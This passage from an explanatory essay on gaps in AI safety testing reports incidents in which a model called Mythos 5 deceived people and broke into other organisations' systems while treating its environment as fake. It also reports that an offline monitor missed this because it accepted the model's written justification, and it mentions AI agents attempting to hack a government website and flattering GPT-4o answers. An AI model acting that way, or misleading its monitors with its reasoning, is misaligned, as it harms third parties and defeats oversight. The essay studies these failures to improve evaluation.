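Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. The testing had a situation gap, because it never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic later built simulated exercises of this kind and ran each model 150 times, the failure was not especially rare. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

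These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the computer systems were real but treated the people as bots or actors. This time the situation really was fake, so the new test can show that a model behaves recklessly when it thinks nothing is real, but even with a better auditor it could not reproduce the original mistake of treating the real internet as fake.

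The release tests had shown one weak sign of the problem. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and it earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. The other's training left these tasks out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Alignment tests rated the version without the tasks slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and, as with GPT-4o, evidence that people liked the model outweighed the weak test result. Anthropic released it and now regards that decision as a mistake.

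The incidents also give some rare evidence of what happens to a failure nobody is testing for. Before investigating them, Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning closely. It then wrote 12 scenarios that brought out biased reasoning, ran each five times on current and older models, and had a language model score the results from 1 (best) to 10.

Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic attributes the drop to training changes it made for other reasons. This counts against the strong conclusion that success on visible failures is no evidence about the failures tests miss, since a failure outside the tests became less common as developers worked on other things.

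It did not fall steadily, though. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged about 2.4, and its successor Mythos 5 about 4. Anthropic's alignment tests at release had rated the two as generally comparable. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because the researchers designed the scenarios after its incident and chose ones that brought out the failure in it and other models. Even so, this is about as close as a real case has come to the earlier arithmetic, in which two models get nearly the same test score but one has more hidden failures.

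### A monitor that accepted the model's explanation

Anthropic then checked whether its monitoring tools would have caught the first three incidents. One of these tools, an offline monitor, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness, then applies a second filter.

This monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written explanation that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the explanations but kept the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

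This was a grading gap, and Anthropic's staff had made much the same error in July, when they took the model's account of the simulation at face value. The same misleading text seems to have affected both the human evaluators and the language model evaluator, though one might have expected them to have different blind spots.

Kumar and colleagues found that a judge usually does better when it can see the source material. The monitor, however, did worse when it could see the model's reasoning, presumably because that reasoning was the model's defence of its own actions. But hiding the reasoning would not always help. In the incident with an unreleased research model, the monitor raised an alarm mainly because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would produce more false alarms.

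Two other tools did better. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in some of Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents, but Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they react to the instructions for the exercise itself. Anthropic's new blocking monitors also catch the incidents reliably. Anthropic built them to detect attempts to leave a test environment, so this result shows only that they work on a failure their designers already had in mind.

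### Faults in the answer key

Benchmarks can also pass inspection and later turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, screened by people, that grades each solution by running tests on the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set.

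Faulty tests like these mark good work as a failure, the opposite of the grading gaps discussed so far. They can still make some models look better than they are. A model that scores much above 84% must be passing some of the faulty tests, perhaps because its training data included the expected solution. The audit did find that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

OpenAI's way of choosing problems also affected what it could find. Models will often fail a test that wrongly rejects correct solutions, so the problem is likely to end up among the 138. If a test wrongly accepts bad solutions, models will usually pass it, and OpenAI would have had no reason to look. The audit therefore provides good evidence about false alarms but very little about missed failures.

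Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has had to correct FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. Specialists wrote these problems, and mathematics is supposed to have definite right answers, so errors on this scale are a reason not to treat any fixed answer key as beyond dispute.

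### How far a count of past misses can be trusted

A later audit gives a minimum count of failures. Anthropic knew of three incidents after the July search and four after August. Further searches may raise that number, but will lower it only if someone decides that an incident was not a failure.

Audits can also correct people's confidence in new tests. If a company rereads 20 tests it once considered clean and finds serious misses in five, it has good reason to doubt the next clean result. But it can't treat one in four as a reliable failure rate, even for the old tests, because the second reader has blind spots too. A new model may also fail in ways the old ones did not.

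Most published cases are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because people usually audit a test when something has made them suspicious. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of what had happened at OpenAI. Routine audits would give a fairer picture. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic search of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests for faults in the testing and distinctive failures by the models. It found refusals and problems with the tools models had to use. Either could make a model look less capable than it is, and a table of scores would not show why.

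The main weakness of later audits is that they can come months after a failure, when even an auditor who recognises it may not be able to trace it. Claude's first known intrusion took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. UK testers noticed a related problem within days, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of their 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In late September, the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had apparently tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. According to Associated Press, Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were.

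### Replaying old conversations before release

Developers can get some of the benefit of real use before release by testing a new model on conversations that people had with older ones. OpenAI described such a method in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The new model responds to about 1.3 million of these past conversations, and developers identify the bad answers and use them to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release.

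In this kind of test, users choose the situations. None of the business-plan company's raters thought of objecting to the assistant three times, but some customers will have objected that often, and a replay would include their conversations. It would also include typing mistakes, odd requests and long digressions that testers rarely invent. Prompts from real use should also be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

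OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the method predicts that a behaviour will appear in 10 of every 100,000 messages, the true figure will be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. This is accurate enough to tell a common problem from an uncommon one, but it may not be enough to tell whether an update has made a problem slightly worse.

The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 1.3 million conversations would contain only six or seven examples if each conversation supplies one new answer. Behaviour this rare can still matter in a very popular product. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users sent ten messages each, it would appear 25,000 times a week.

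Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that older models lacked. A user who gave up on a long task last year may hand all of it to the new model. Replayed chats would probably not have included anything like Anthropic's security exercises, in which Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours. Recorded users also can't react to the new model, so even if it gives better advice, the user's next message will still be a reply to the old advice.

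Replaying conversations therefore narrows the situation gap a good deal but leaves the grading gap unchanged, because a person or model still has to decide which of the new answers are bad. Comparing the predictions with what happens after release may not help. If the same grader counts the failures both times, the predicted and observed rates of any failure it can't recognise will both be zero, and the prediction will look perfect.

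OpenAI could have replayed old conversations through the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Many would have come from people asking for advice, and the update's answers would have flattered them. A grader trained to predict users' thumbs-up clicks would probably have given those answers high scores.
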